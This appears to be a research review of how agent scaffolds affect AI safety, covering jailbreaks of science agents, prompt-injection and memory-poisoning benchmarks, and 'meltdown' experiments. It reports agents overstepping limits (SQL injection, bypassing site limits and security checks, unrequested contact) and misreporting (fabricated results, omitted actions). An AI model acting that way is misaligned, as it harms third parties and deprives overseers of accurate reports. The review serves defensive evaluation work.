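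The 70-point rise is partly due to pass@3, which counts a request as successful if any of three attempts gets a harmful answer. For someone who asks only once, the average rate of harmful answers rises 48.7 points, from 1.3% with GPT-5.2 alone to 50.0% with DrugAgent running on GPT-5.2. If every request had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) would succeed within three attempts. The actual figure of 72% suggests that some requests succeed nearly every time while others rarely do.

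When an effect is small, the choice of score can reverse the result. When the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, a known way to weaken refusals, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average score from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised its pass@3 score from 36% to 40%.

Some scaffolds protected against this rewording. CACTUS lowered pass@3 under it for all four models, by 6 to 14 points. But an adaptive attack called PAIR, which keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's earlier answers, succeeded more often against the agent than against the bare model in 19 of the 20 combinations. Its success rate rose from 2% against GPT-5.5 alone to 38–60% in the scaffolds, and from 2% to 8–30% for GPT-6-Luna. The newest model's good results on direct requests therefore didn't carry over to PAIR.

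The low baselines for PAIR are suspicious, however. Against GPT-5.5 alone, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests, while asking directly succeeded on 4% and the past-tense version on 26%. An adaptive attack should not do worse than asking directly. Because of the cost, Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once on each system, and all five comparisons for a model share the same baseline run. PAIR also writes new prompts for each system, so the agent and the bare model received different prompts. The scaffolds probably do weaken GPT-5.5, since even their lowest rate of 38% exceeds every rate for the bare model, but the increase of up to 58 points may be an overestimate.

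Three instances of GPT-5.5, each with different instructions, judged whether an answer advanced the harmful request, but nobody with chemical expertise checked whether the harmful answers would work. DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its dangerous-sounding chemistry may well be wrong. Worse scientific performance does not explain the loss of safety, because ChemToolAgent raised the science score to 68% and still increased harmful answers. STELLA raised the score to 76% without increasing them.

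GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the direct requests on its own and 8.7% in DrugAgent, yet an average of 1.3% of its answers in DrugAgent were harmful. Most of those answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and the totals don't show what they contained. If the agent was trying to help and failing, a more capable model in the same scaffold could do harm. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on technical errors to prevent harm. The refusal rates come from a keyword search, a crude method. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

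### Why the results differ so much

Both 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Its share of safe answers fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points in Gringras's scaffolds, while its share of harmful answers to direct requests rose by 0 to 70 points in Lee and colleagues' scaffolds.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions Gringras used call for a refusal, and the rest test whether the model answers well. If a model refused all 125 without a scaffold and answered all of them with one, its overall score would fall by only 4.8 points. There is a hint of how an overall score can hide lost refusals in the benchmark that mixes dangerous and harmless requests. Scores on it improved under map-reduce largely because models refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous ones,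 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

The two experiments also score incompetence in opposite ways. If a scaffold confuses a model, the model's wrong answers on TruthfulQA count as unsafe, but its useless answers to harmful chemistry requests count as safe, even when it was trying to comply. DrugAgent, which does badly on science questions, would probably look less safe on the first kind of test and safer on the second.

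Differences in scoring add to the gap. Gringras took one answer per question, with randomness switched off on models that supported this, and used an answer key for about four fifths of the scores. Lee and colleagues gave the model three chances and relied entirely on model judges. A judge that is uniformly too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison less than an absolute rate, because it scores both sides. But one that tends to mistake long technical answers for useful ones would still favour the model with the scaffold if the scaffold makes answers longer.

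The scaffolds were also very different. Gringras wrote small, generic ones for the experiment, which made it possible to trace where the answer options disappeared. The science scaffolds had their own specialised instructions, tools and sequences of calls, and are closer to software that people install. A 70-point increase in one of them doesn't mean that a typical scaffold has an effect that large, and neither experiment covers a personal assistant such as OpenClaw, with a mailbox and months of notes.

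### Explanations for weaker refusal

Access to tools has the best experimental support as a cause of weaker refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful tasks from the agent benchmark AgentHarm. Prompts that only framed the model as an agent did not lower the refusal rate. It rose from 97.1% to 99.0% in one model and from 94.1% to 96.3% in the other, changes small enough to be chance. Giving the models tools lowered the rate, and asking them to act with those tools lowered it further.

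Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar effect in five models of different sizes. They wrote 2,304 prompts that present the same requests as plain text, with tools, and with tools plus adversarial wording. Even without the adversarial wording, 10–52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. This percentage counts only the cases that got worse, whereas the change in attack success rate also subtracts any requests that a model accepted in chat but refused when it had tools.

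Tools don't fully explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues switched off Biomni's tools, PAIR still succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 60% of requests, compared with 56% when the tools were on. With GPT-6-Luna, the rate fell from 28% to 22%, still far above the 2% for the model alone. Disabling STELLA's memory or its external tools also made little difference. The scaffold's instructions and repeated model calls are the likely remaining explanations, but the researchers did not test them separately. They also caution that removing one part can disrupt the others. STELLA, for example, needs its code interpreter to produce a final answer, so they left it on.

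Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. In each, they identified a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, and artificially strengthened it. Unsafe tool calls almost disappeared, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. They conclude that this pattern influences whether a model acts but explains only part of the difference between chat and tool use.

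A scaffold may also leave the model without a practical way to refuse. If the software expects a tool call at every step, a written refusal may not fit the format. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in a scaffold that had no step for safety reasoning and no refusal mechanism. When the researchers added a safety reasoning step and let the model choose refusal as an action, both models refused more than 90% of these tasks. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. With the additions, GPT-4o completed 93% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 completed 99%. The researchers made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

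The broadest explanation is that refusal learned in chat doesn't carry over to a scaffold, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suspected. Chiang and colleagues and Gringras both propose versions of this idea, which would explain the effects of tools, system prompts and step-by-step action. It remains a conjecture because none of these researchers could see the commercial models' training data. GPT-6-Luna's results on direct requests are consistent with OpenAI having trained it to refuse inside agents, but also with the model having simply become better at recognising dangerous chemistry.

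## Attack tests on complete agent systems

An installed agent keeps notes, loads skills and holds working passwords, and an attacker can try to exploit any of them. Researchers test how often such attacks succeed by installing a whole agent in an isolated environment, attacking it and checking what it did. The main benchmarks of this kind compare complete agents with each other, not with a model without a scaffold, so they can't measure how much danger a scaffold adds.

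### How an attack test works

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and similar always-on assistants with SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 tasks. Each task starts in a new container so that one attack can't affect the next. A setup program fills the agent's workspace with ordinary project files that contain fake passwords and keys, each with a unique marker. It also adds the hostile material, such as a skill, a document or an e-mail.

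A simulated user then gives the agent a reasonable task. Afterwards, a script searches for the markers in up to nine places, including the agent's reply, its outgoing messages, its memory files and the gateway's log. For attacks on memory, the test restarts the gateway and runs a second conversation to see whether the planted instruction still influences the agent. The script checks files and records because the agent's own account can be wrong. For example, the agent may report that it sent a file when the sending failed.

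The user in SafeClawArena is honest, so a good agent does the job and ignores the planted instruction. In other tests, the user requests the harmful task, and the agent should refuse. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) included both well-meaning and malicious users. It gave agents a real browser, terminal, file system and messaging platform, and more than 350 multi-turn tasks. Of the tasks it classed as vulnerable, agents behaved unsafely in 49% with Claude Sonnet 4, the best of seven models, and 73% with o3-mini, the worst. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

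A benchmark can count an agent's carelessness as a successful attack even when nobody has attacked the agent. In 11 SafeClawArena tasks, the user asks to see how a project is configured, and the agent fails if it displays the passwords in the files.

### Test scaffolds and production software

Niu and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks. Six ran the model in a scaffold written for the test, and one scored recordings of earlier runs. A test scaffold usually lacks some components that users install, such as persistent memory, a scheduler or a plugin loader, so the benchmark can't include attacks on them. Some of the failures it finds may also come from the test scaffold itself, and users would never encounter those. SafeClawArena therefore runs the released versions of OpenClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant of OpenClaw with added defences). It simulates only Google's office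 services.

An OpenClaw skill can include a plugin, which is code that the gateway loads into its own process. All 20 malicious plugins in the benchmark worked in OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model. Their code ran without the model's involvement, so a better model could not have prevented these attacks. None worked in SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins from skills. With Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, 89 of the 406 attacks succeeded, including these 20.

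Small test scaffolds are still useful for tracing the cause of a failure, as Gringras did. Production software also changes quickly. SafeClawArena tested March 2026 versions of OpenClaw and NemoClaw, months before OpenClaw 2.0.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 attack scenarios in ten independently developed production applications, including ones for e-mail, online shopping and share trading. The attacker must get hostile text to the agent through the application's own interfaces and permissions. The environment is still partly artificial, because some outside services are simulated to avoid actions such as placing real share orders.

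### Hostile content that persists

A malicious instruction can cause harm some time after the agent follows it. In one SafeClawArena case, a skill contained an instruction to copy passwords into the agent's memory. After a restart, the user asked for a routine check of the settings, and the agent displayed the passwords.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 328 test cases for such delayed attacks. The hostile content typically enters through something the agent reads, then persists in a memory file, a skill, a tool's stored data, a conversation summary or a file that another agent will use. After a restart or a similar break, the user makes a harmless request, and the test checks whether the agent does something nobody authorised. The cases are variations on 79 designs, so they are less diverse than 328 separately designed cases would be.

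To check whether persistence causes the harm, the researchers ran 279 of the cases in five versions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The complete attack succeeded in 72 cases. When they replaced the hostile source with a harmless one, a single case still counted as a success. Blocking the storage step left seven successes, and deleting the stored content just before the final request left five. No case succeeded when the final request was unrelated.

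Nearly all the harm therefore depended on the stored content. An owner who finds and deletes a planted note in time should be largely safe from this kind of attack, but owners may not know where to look, as the researchers did.

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) test separately whether attackers can plant hostile content in an agent and whether that content later causes harm. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write tasks, attacks and imitation websites, and selected 330 cases for the benchmark RedClaw-Bench. In 150 cases, outside material tries to get the agent to store a hostile instruction or install a hostile skill. In another 150, the hostile content is already in place, and the test is whether it causes harm during a later task. The remaining 30 are ordinary prompt injections that act immediately.

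The success of an attack depends considerably on which file the attacker reaches. In OpenClaw, attempts to plant an instruction in the file describing the agent's personality succeeded 71.1% of the time. Hostile instructions already in the file of operating instructions caused harm in 77.8% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat the personality file as less sensitive and give the operating instructions more authority. Multiplying the two rates would not give the chance of a complete attack, because they come from different cases and different files.

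### One model in several scaffolds

*HarnessSafe* includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in three programs. Attacks succeeded in 13 of 328 cases (4.0%) in OpenAI's programming agent Codex CLI, 17 of 327 (5.2%) in OpenClaw, and 53 of 313 (16.9%) in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code had 15 fewer cases than Codex CLI, but its rate would still be 16.2% if the attacks in those 15 had all failed.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so it probably comes from the rest of the set-up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues go further and attribute the gap between Claude Code and Codex to "the harness alone". They base this on their own score, which gives more points the earlier an attack stops. Claude Code scored 39.4 and Codex 62.3, but they calculated the two scores on different sets of cases, and they warn in their appendix that such comparisons describe complete configurations, not isolated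 scaffolds.

With the instructions, tools and permissions used in this test, Claude Code let through about four times as many attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol as Codex did. The comparison doesn't show which part of the setup caused the difference. The cause may even be a poor fit between Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol, because Anthropic builds Claude Code for its own models. The comparison also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol is more or less vulnerable in either program than on its own.

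A scaffold that protects one model may also do little for another. Niu and colleagues tested five models in each of their three scaffolds.

| Successful attacks in SafeClawArena (%) | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |

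SeClaw greatly reduced successful attacks on the two GPT models but made little difference to the others. Some of its advantage comes from lacking the plugin loader and some of the settings that 26 of the 406 attacks need, so those attacks fail automatically. With GPT-5.4, successful attacks fell from 283 in OpenClaw to 89 in SeClaw, a drop of 194, of which the missing features explain at most 26. With Gemini 3 Flash, they fell from 237 to 212, and the missing features could explain the whole drop.

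Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in SeClaw than in OpenClaw on the 380 attacks that can work in both scaffolds, with 85 successful attacks in SeClaw and between 63 and 69 in OpenClaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse in SeClaw on these attacks. Niu and colleagues' explanation is that SeClaw makes an agent send notifications through a form with required fields. Gemini often left passwords out of the free-form messages it wrote in OpenClaw, but it supplied the real values when SeClaw's form required them.

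*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, Moonshot's own service built on OpenClaw. The benchmark has 205 harmful tasks in 13 categories that follow the stages of a computer break-in. Attempts to spread to other machines on a network succeeded 8.3% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.7% in KimiClaw. Attempts to obtain outside resources for an attack succeeded 14.3% of the time in OpenClaw and 57.1% in KimiClaw.

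Wang and colleagues attribute these increases to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser controls. But in the same comparison, credential theft fell from 28.6% to 14.3%, and sending data out fell from 20% to zero. KimiClaw's web page rejects messages that contain certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent, which may explain part of these decreases. The categories are small (the figures for spreading to other machines are consistent with one and eight successes in 12 tasks), so only the largest differences deserve much weight. The results still suggest that a scaffold can increase one danger while reducing another.

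### Several models in one scaffold

For the reverse comparison, *HarnessSafe* ran six models in the same version of Claude Code, with the same tools and permission settings.

| Model in Claude Code | Scored runs | Successful attacks | Hostile content returned, but no unsafe attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 316 | 4 (1.3%) | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 317 | 9 (2.8%) | 204 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 313 | 53 (16.9%) | 207 |
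| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 328 | 81 (24.7%) | 109 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 326 | 174 (53.4%) | 110 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 317 | 172 (54.3%) | 77 |

Every model ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code, so the range from 1.3% to 54.3% comes from the models or from how well each one works with it. But in the permissive mode that the researchers chose, Claude Code didn't reliably stop these attacks when the model went along with them.

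The last column counts runs in which the hostile content influenced something the agent stored or did, survived the break and came back during the later task, but the agent made no observable unsafe attempt. With Claude Opus 4.7, this was 204 of the 317 runs, or 64%. The low attack success rate therefore depended heavily on how the model behaved after the content came back. An owner who switched to a cheaper model might keep the same memory files and lose that protection.

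Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in OpenClaw. With Kimi K2.5, 28.6% of attempts to steal credentials and 20% of attempts to send data out succeeded, but none did with GPT-5.4 mini.

A model that resists most attacks can still be weak against one type. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the lowest overall attack success rate in OpenClaw and NemoClaw. But in NemoClaw, 16 of 20 attacks that hid harmful code in a skill's script succeeded against it, compared with eight against GPT-5.4. The user had asked the agent to run the script, and Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus complied more often because it follows instructions more closely.

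### Safer agents that do less

Because an agent that does nothing is safe from most of these attacks, RedClaw-Bench also records how often the agent completes the user's legitimate task. The table below shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six scaffolds. The "planting" columns cover attempts to store hostile content, and the "later harm" columns cover tasks that start with that content already stored.

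| Scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Planting: ASR (%) | Planting: user's tasks completed (%) | Later harm: ASR (%) | Later harm: user's tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 81.3 |
| Nanobot | 56.7 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| NemoClaw | 60.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7 | 75.3 | 30.0 | 64.0 |
| SeClaw | 6.0 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code | 26.7 | 56.7 | 21.7 | 50.0 |

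Li, Hu and colleagues classify NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw as security-oriented. NemoClaw was barely safer than OpenClaw with this model. SeClaw was much safer but completed far fewer tasks.

According to the paper's introduction, the systems with lower attack rates all sacrifice significant functionality. ZeroClaw is a partial exception. In the planting test, it cut successful attacks from 62.0% to 18.7% and completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw. In the other test, it was again much safer but completed 17 percentage points fewer tasks.

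In both tests, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Claude Code as against OpenClaw, but Claude Code also completed fewer tasks, by 19 percentage points in one test and 31 in the other. Part of this gap in completed tasks may come from the choice of tasks, because Claude Code is mainly a programming tool and the benchmark imitates a personal assistant's work with mailboxes, calendars and shared drives. The gap might be much smaller on programming tasks. The tests also used each program's default settings, and a default that waits for a person's approval could stop an automated run.

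The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Some of the percentages for Claude Code and Codex are impossible with 150 cases, but all of them are possible with 60. With 60 cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 to 13 percentage points. Even with that margin, Claude Code is clearly safer than OpenClaw in this benchmark and clearly less useful in at least the second test.

### Why success rates from different benchmarks can't be ranked

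Attacks on Codex succeeded in 4.0% of cases in HarnessSafe and 65.0% in each of the two main parts of RedClaw-Bench. The tests used different models (GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4, respectively), but large gaps also occur with the same model. Attacks on SeClaw running Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 49.8% of cases in SafeClawArena and at most 16.7% in RedClaw-Bench.

Attack success rates depend heavily on how researchers choose their attacks. For RedClaw-Bench, Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After they had generated 1,500 samples, 20.1% of the planting attacks and 46.1% of the others had qualified. This selection partly explains OpenClaw's high attack success rates on the benchmark.

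The same selection complicates the comparison with AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark from 2024. Attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in AgentDojo, compared with more than 60% in the planting part of RedClaw-Bench. Li and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo is out of date. They may well be right, but a benchmark built from attacks that have already worked would produce higher rates even if AgentDojo were still up to date.

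A benchmark can also include tasks that are barely harmful. With GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw, about 40 of Wang and colleagues' tasks succeeded. About 26 of those involved gathering information about a computer or network, often with commands that administrators use every day. For example, an agent asked to list open network connections may be helping an intruder or someone trying to fix a printer.

Permission settings differ both between benchmarks and within them. RedClaw-Bench uses the official defaults, while HarnessSafe uses the most permissive mode that can run unattended. HarnessSafe gave Codex full access to the machine but blocked Google's Gemini CLI from running operating-system commands in 688 of 690 stages.

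The number of attempts also affects the results, as it did in the tests of science agents. *HarnessSafe* scores one attempt per case. In RedClaw-Bench, every selected attack should have worked once on DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, but only 81.3% of the planting attacks worked there in the main test.

An agent can seem safe only because it is incompetent. When hostile content was already in place, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 20.0% of cases in NemoClaw and 44.7% in OpenClaw. But the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks in NemoClaw (32.0%, compared with 52.7% in OpenClaw), so some attacks may have failed because it did too little for them to succeed. *HarnessSafe* partly addresses this problem by excluding unfinished runs from the rate instead of counting them as safe. This makes the rate fairer but leaves fewer cases, with only 202 of 328 remaining for Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's programming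 agent.

Zhou and colleagues point out that even when an agent works well, an attack may fail only because the hostile text never reached it. A low attack success rate is better evidence of safety when the records show that the agent read the hostile text and still finished the user's task.

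## Experiments with ordinary errors and no attacker

An agent can do harm on an honest task even when nobody is attacking it. Files go missing and websites refuse connections on any computer, and an agent that meets such an obstacle may stop, ask its user or look for a way round. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, tested which of these agents do. They define an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, without any hostile input. (*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" differently, for long runs that collapse into incoherent loops.)

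Researchers already knew that agents make harmful mistakes even when the request is harmless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites ToolEmu, a 2024 study in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Jha and colleagues add a trigger they can switch on and off.

### Simulating an error

The researchers ran each agent in a container that imitates faults in a computer and its network. A small library inside the container intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system and can, for instance, drop a network connection. A proxy, a program between the agent and the web, intercepts requests to chosen sites and returns substitute content, such as the 404 error a web server sends when a page doesn't exist. The agent can still reach the rest of the internet, so it can look elsewhere.

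Each of the seven scenarios combines an honest request with one error. In the simplest of the four local scenarios, the user wants a two-sentence summary of a file that doesn't exist. In the other three, a script needs a missing software package, the agent lacks permission to read a file, or the user asks for a value from a file that only an administrator can open. In the three web scenarios, the agent encounters a 404 error, a page that lacks some of the requested details, or a 429 error, which means the site has received too many requests. The 404 scenario uses copies of the homepages of ten randomly chosen machine-learning researchers, stored in the container to keep the agents' traffic away from the real sites.

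Every scenario also has a version without the error. In 406 successful error-free runs, the researchers found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. These runs had 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in runs with errors. The error therefore seems to trigger nearly all of the harm, although the 406 runs exclude any error-free runs that failed.

The main model was GPT-5, which ran in four scaffolds. Two of them, Codex and Claw Code, are programming agents. The third, the HAL Generalist Agent, comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for comparing agents. The fourth, Magentic-One, divides a task among several specialised agents. Seven other models ran in Magentic-One, and five of them also ran in Codex. A small pilot study tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

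### What counts as a meltdown

The researchers based their list of unsafe behaviours on what GPT-5 did in the runs. One language model searched the records for anything that might matter for security, privacy, safety or honesty, and a second sorted the results into categories. The researchers then revised the categories by hand over three rounds and ended with 13 behaviours in five groups.

| Group | Behaviours |
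|---|---|
| Going beyond the task | Searching the computer widely; searching the web widely; reading unrelated local files; showing the user personal data gathered online |
| Misleading reports | Making false or unsupported claims |
| Unauthorised contact | Contacting third parties, or preparing to |
| Weakening security | Advising the user to weaken it; getting round a website's limits; using administrator rights; changing file permissions; switching off protection on a web connection |
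| Reaching private information | Trying to open protected files; disclosing private content |

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, applied these labels to the runs. For each behaviour, it also recorded the severity, how far the agent got (only planned, attempted or succeeded), and whether the final answer told the user about it. The headline figures leave out low-severity behaviours, which are narrow actions with negligible risk. A behaviour can be rated medium severity even if the agent only planned the action or was blocked from completing it.

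### How often agents melted down

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, with an average of two in each affected run. The four main scaffolds had 1,244 affected runs out of 1,920, and the Claude Code pilot had 53 out of 80. Every pairing of model and scaffold produced some such behaviour, but the rate depended heavily on the error.

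| Error, all models (pilot excluded) | Runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests (429) | 180 | 91.7% |
| File needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| File not found | 180 | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page not found (404) | 840 | 69.5% |
| Part of a web page missing | 180 | 14.4% |
| Software package missing | 180 | 10.6% |

The 404 scenario supplied almost half of these runs, but this hardly affects the overall average, which would be 62% if each scenario counted equally.

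The agents left 48.9% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final answers. Some of these behaviours were only plans, which an agent has little reason to mention, but the agents also left out 41.0% of the behaviours they carried out.

In one of the published runs, GPT-5 in Magentic-One had to analyse a data file on a researcher's website, but the run began with a 429 error. The agent reloaded the page, guessed at other addresses, tried an internet archive and then fetched pages through an outside service. This turned up the researcher's CV, which contained an e-mail address. The agent wrote to that address asking for the data, then searched the researcher's GitHub account until the run ended. No message left the container, because the e-mail tool only simulated sending.

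In another run, GPT-5 got a 404 error, fetched a Google search page instead, and treated the page's code as the missing data. It produced a statistical profile of that code and reported that the analysis had succeeded. This is harmful because the user may rely on the false result.

### One error in four scaffolds

The 404 scenario shows the scaffold's effect most clearly. GPT-5 ran 120 times in each of the four scaffolds, with the same ten websites and two wordings of the request.

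| Runs out of 120 with this behaviour (GPT-5, 404 error) | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting third parties, or preparing to | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Searching the web widely | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Switching off connection security | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Getting round a website's limits | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

All runs used the same model, but the share with unrequested contact ranged from zero in Claw Code to more than half in HAL. Although the 120 runs aren't fully independent, because each combination of website and wording appeared six times, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Unrequested contact here also includes drafting a message that the agent never sent and collecting someone's details in order to write to them.

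Despite the zero for Claw Code, GPT-5 still behaved unsafely there. In 37 runs it switched off protection on its web connection, for example by skipping the check that a site is genuine, compared with three runs in Codex. When a local file was missing, GPT-5 in Claw Code contacted or prepared to contact someone in 5 of 18 runs. In this experiment, the scaffold changed the kind of unsafe behaviour at least as much as the amount.

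The type of product doesn't explain the differences in contact. Codex and Claw Code are both programming agents, but Codex had 40 cases and Claw Code had none. Of the two general-purpose systems, HAL had 65 and Magentic-One had 8.

Persistence doesn't explain them either. In Magentic-One, runs with a meltdown after a 404 error took about five times as many steps as error-free runs. In HAL, they took about two and a half times as many, although HAL had far more contact. In Codex, they were 94% shorter than error-free runs. GPT-5 apparently gave up early there and often made claims to the user that it hadn't established. These claims may be less serious than they sound, because the label for false claims includes stating without proof that a file doesn't exist.

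The remaining possible causes are the scaffolds' standing instructions, how they present tools, and their rules for ending a run. Chiang and colleagues swapped the parts of their browser agent one at a time, but Jha and colleagues did not do this with the scaffolds, so the cause is unknown. Like the benchmarks of complete agents, the comparison by Jha and colleagues also did not test the model without a scaffold.

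### Capability, thinking effort and persistence

Better models showed five of the 13 behaviours more often: searching the computer, searching the web, reading unrelated files, getting round a website's limits and switching off connection security. Each became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. If the order of the six models were random, fewer than one of the 13 behaviours would be expected to follow both sequences. However, the five tend to occur together in the same long searches, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

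These are also the behaviours that demand the most skill. A weak model may do less harm because it can't find a way round an obstacle, while a model trained heavily on programming can find more of them. The other eight behaviours show no such steady rise. Jha and colleagues call the pattern an indication of an "inverse scaling law", in which more capable models are less safe, but acknowledge that 84 runs for each combination of newer model and scaffold is limited evidence.

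Newer models in the GPT family also reported less of what they had done. GPT-5 reported 74.2% of its medium- and high-severity behaviours, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.2 and 44.0% for GPT-5.4. Model size made no consistent difference.

GPT-5 didn't behave more safely when it reasoned more before acting. The researchers ran it at four reasoning effort settings and found meltdowns at all of them. At higher effort, it generally got around a website's limits, used administrator rights and switched off connection security more often.

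Claude Code has a persistent-goal mode, which keeps prompting the agent until it reaches the user's goal. In the pilot, Opus 4.8 ran 40 times with this mode and 40 times without it. With it, behaviours of medium or high severity rose from 39 to 52, and successful ones from 26 to 35. The success rate stayed at 67%, so persistence produced more attempts without making them more effective. The samples are small, but one run shows how the scaffold can override a sensible decision. Opus met a 404 error, concluded that something was blocking one website, and stopped. After the goal mode prompted it to continue, it bypassed the block, saved instructions for doing so in its memory files and didn't mention those notes in its final answer. The agent wrote this note without the attacker who had to plant one in other experiments. The researchers didn't test whether a later session would use it.

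Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as error-free runs, and runs with a meltdown were longer on average than other runs with errors. Even so, having the scaffold stop an agent after a set number of steps is a poor way to prevent meltdowns. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but cut short 49.8% of the successful error-free runs. A limit of ten would have cut short 10.6% of the successful runs but prevented only 20.0% of the meltdowns.

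### A missing page and a blocked account

The most serious consequence came during a trial run before the main experiment. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 in Magentic-One to open a text file that didn't exist on a real researcher's website, and the container returned a 404 error. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site. It tried search engines, which temporarily blocked it, and an internet archive. It then found the researcher's GitHub account, wrote another program to download all its text files, and read them all.

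One of the files contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. The scaffold sent these requests to OpenAI as part of its prompt. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account and notified its billing contact, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The researchers dropped that website from the study.

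Nobody had attacked the agent, and reading public files on GitHub is legal and ordinary. The problem was that the agent collected material without considering what it was. The provider's screening worked as intended on the text it received, but little in that text showed that the user had only wanted a data file.

### When the error reveals a way in

*Claude Tried to Hack 30 Companies. Nobody Asked It To.*, by the security company Truffle Security, describes a related experiment on copies of corporate websites rather than the live sites. It had appeared by March 2026, when the newsletter Rigorous AppSec (2026) mentioned it. According to the company's summary, which Contra's *Protect Your Website* reproduces, agents received simple research tasks on sites where the normal route to the information was broken, and they found and exploited SQL injection flaws to finish the task.

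A detailed database error is an obstacle, but it can also reveal that a site is open to SQL injection, because it shows how the site handles input. A plain 404 page gives no such clue. Jha and colleagues say that Truffle's agents consistently launch SQL injection attacks after seeing descriptive error messages.

Truffle's result supports the general finding with a different model family and a more clearly harmful act. Searching an archive for a lost page is debatable, but few people would dispute that breaking into a database exceeds a request for research. However, the experimenters closed the legitimate route and left a flawed one open. The experiment is good evidence that these agents will take such a route, but we can't infer much from it about how often they would find one on the web. Truffle also sells security software, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the experiment.

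The obstacle can also be an intended limit rather than an error. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a simulation by the security firm Aikido, in which OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 booked gym classes. The booking page allowed reservations only a week ahead, but the server behind it didn't enforce the limit. The agent exploited this flaw in nine of ten runs, and in five of those it did so after the user's first message.

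### How much the test conditions explain

Jha and colleagues gave Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code full access to files, tools and the command line, and the permission scenario allowed administrator commands without a password. They argue that many people run these programs this way, which is plausible given that OpenClaw's defaults also run commands without asking. Still, the results come from permissive settings. Tighter permissions would block some of these actions, though they would not prevent an agent from making a false claim in its final answer.

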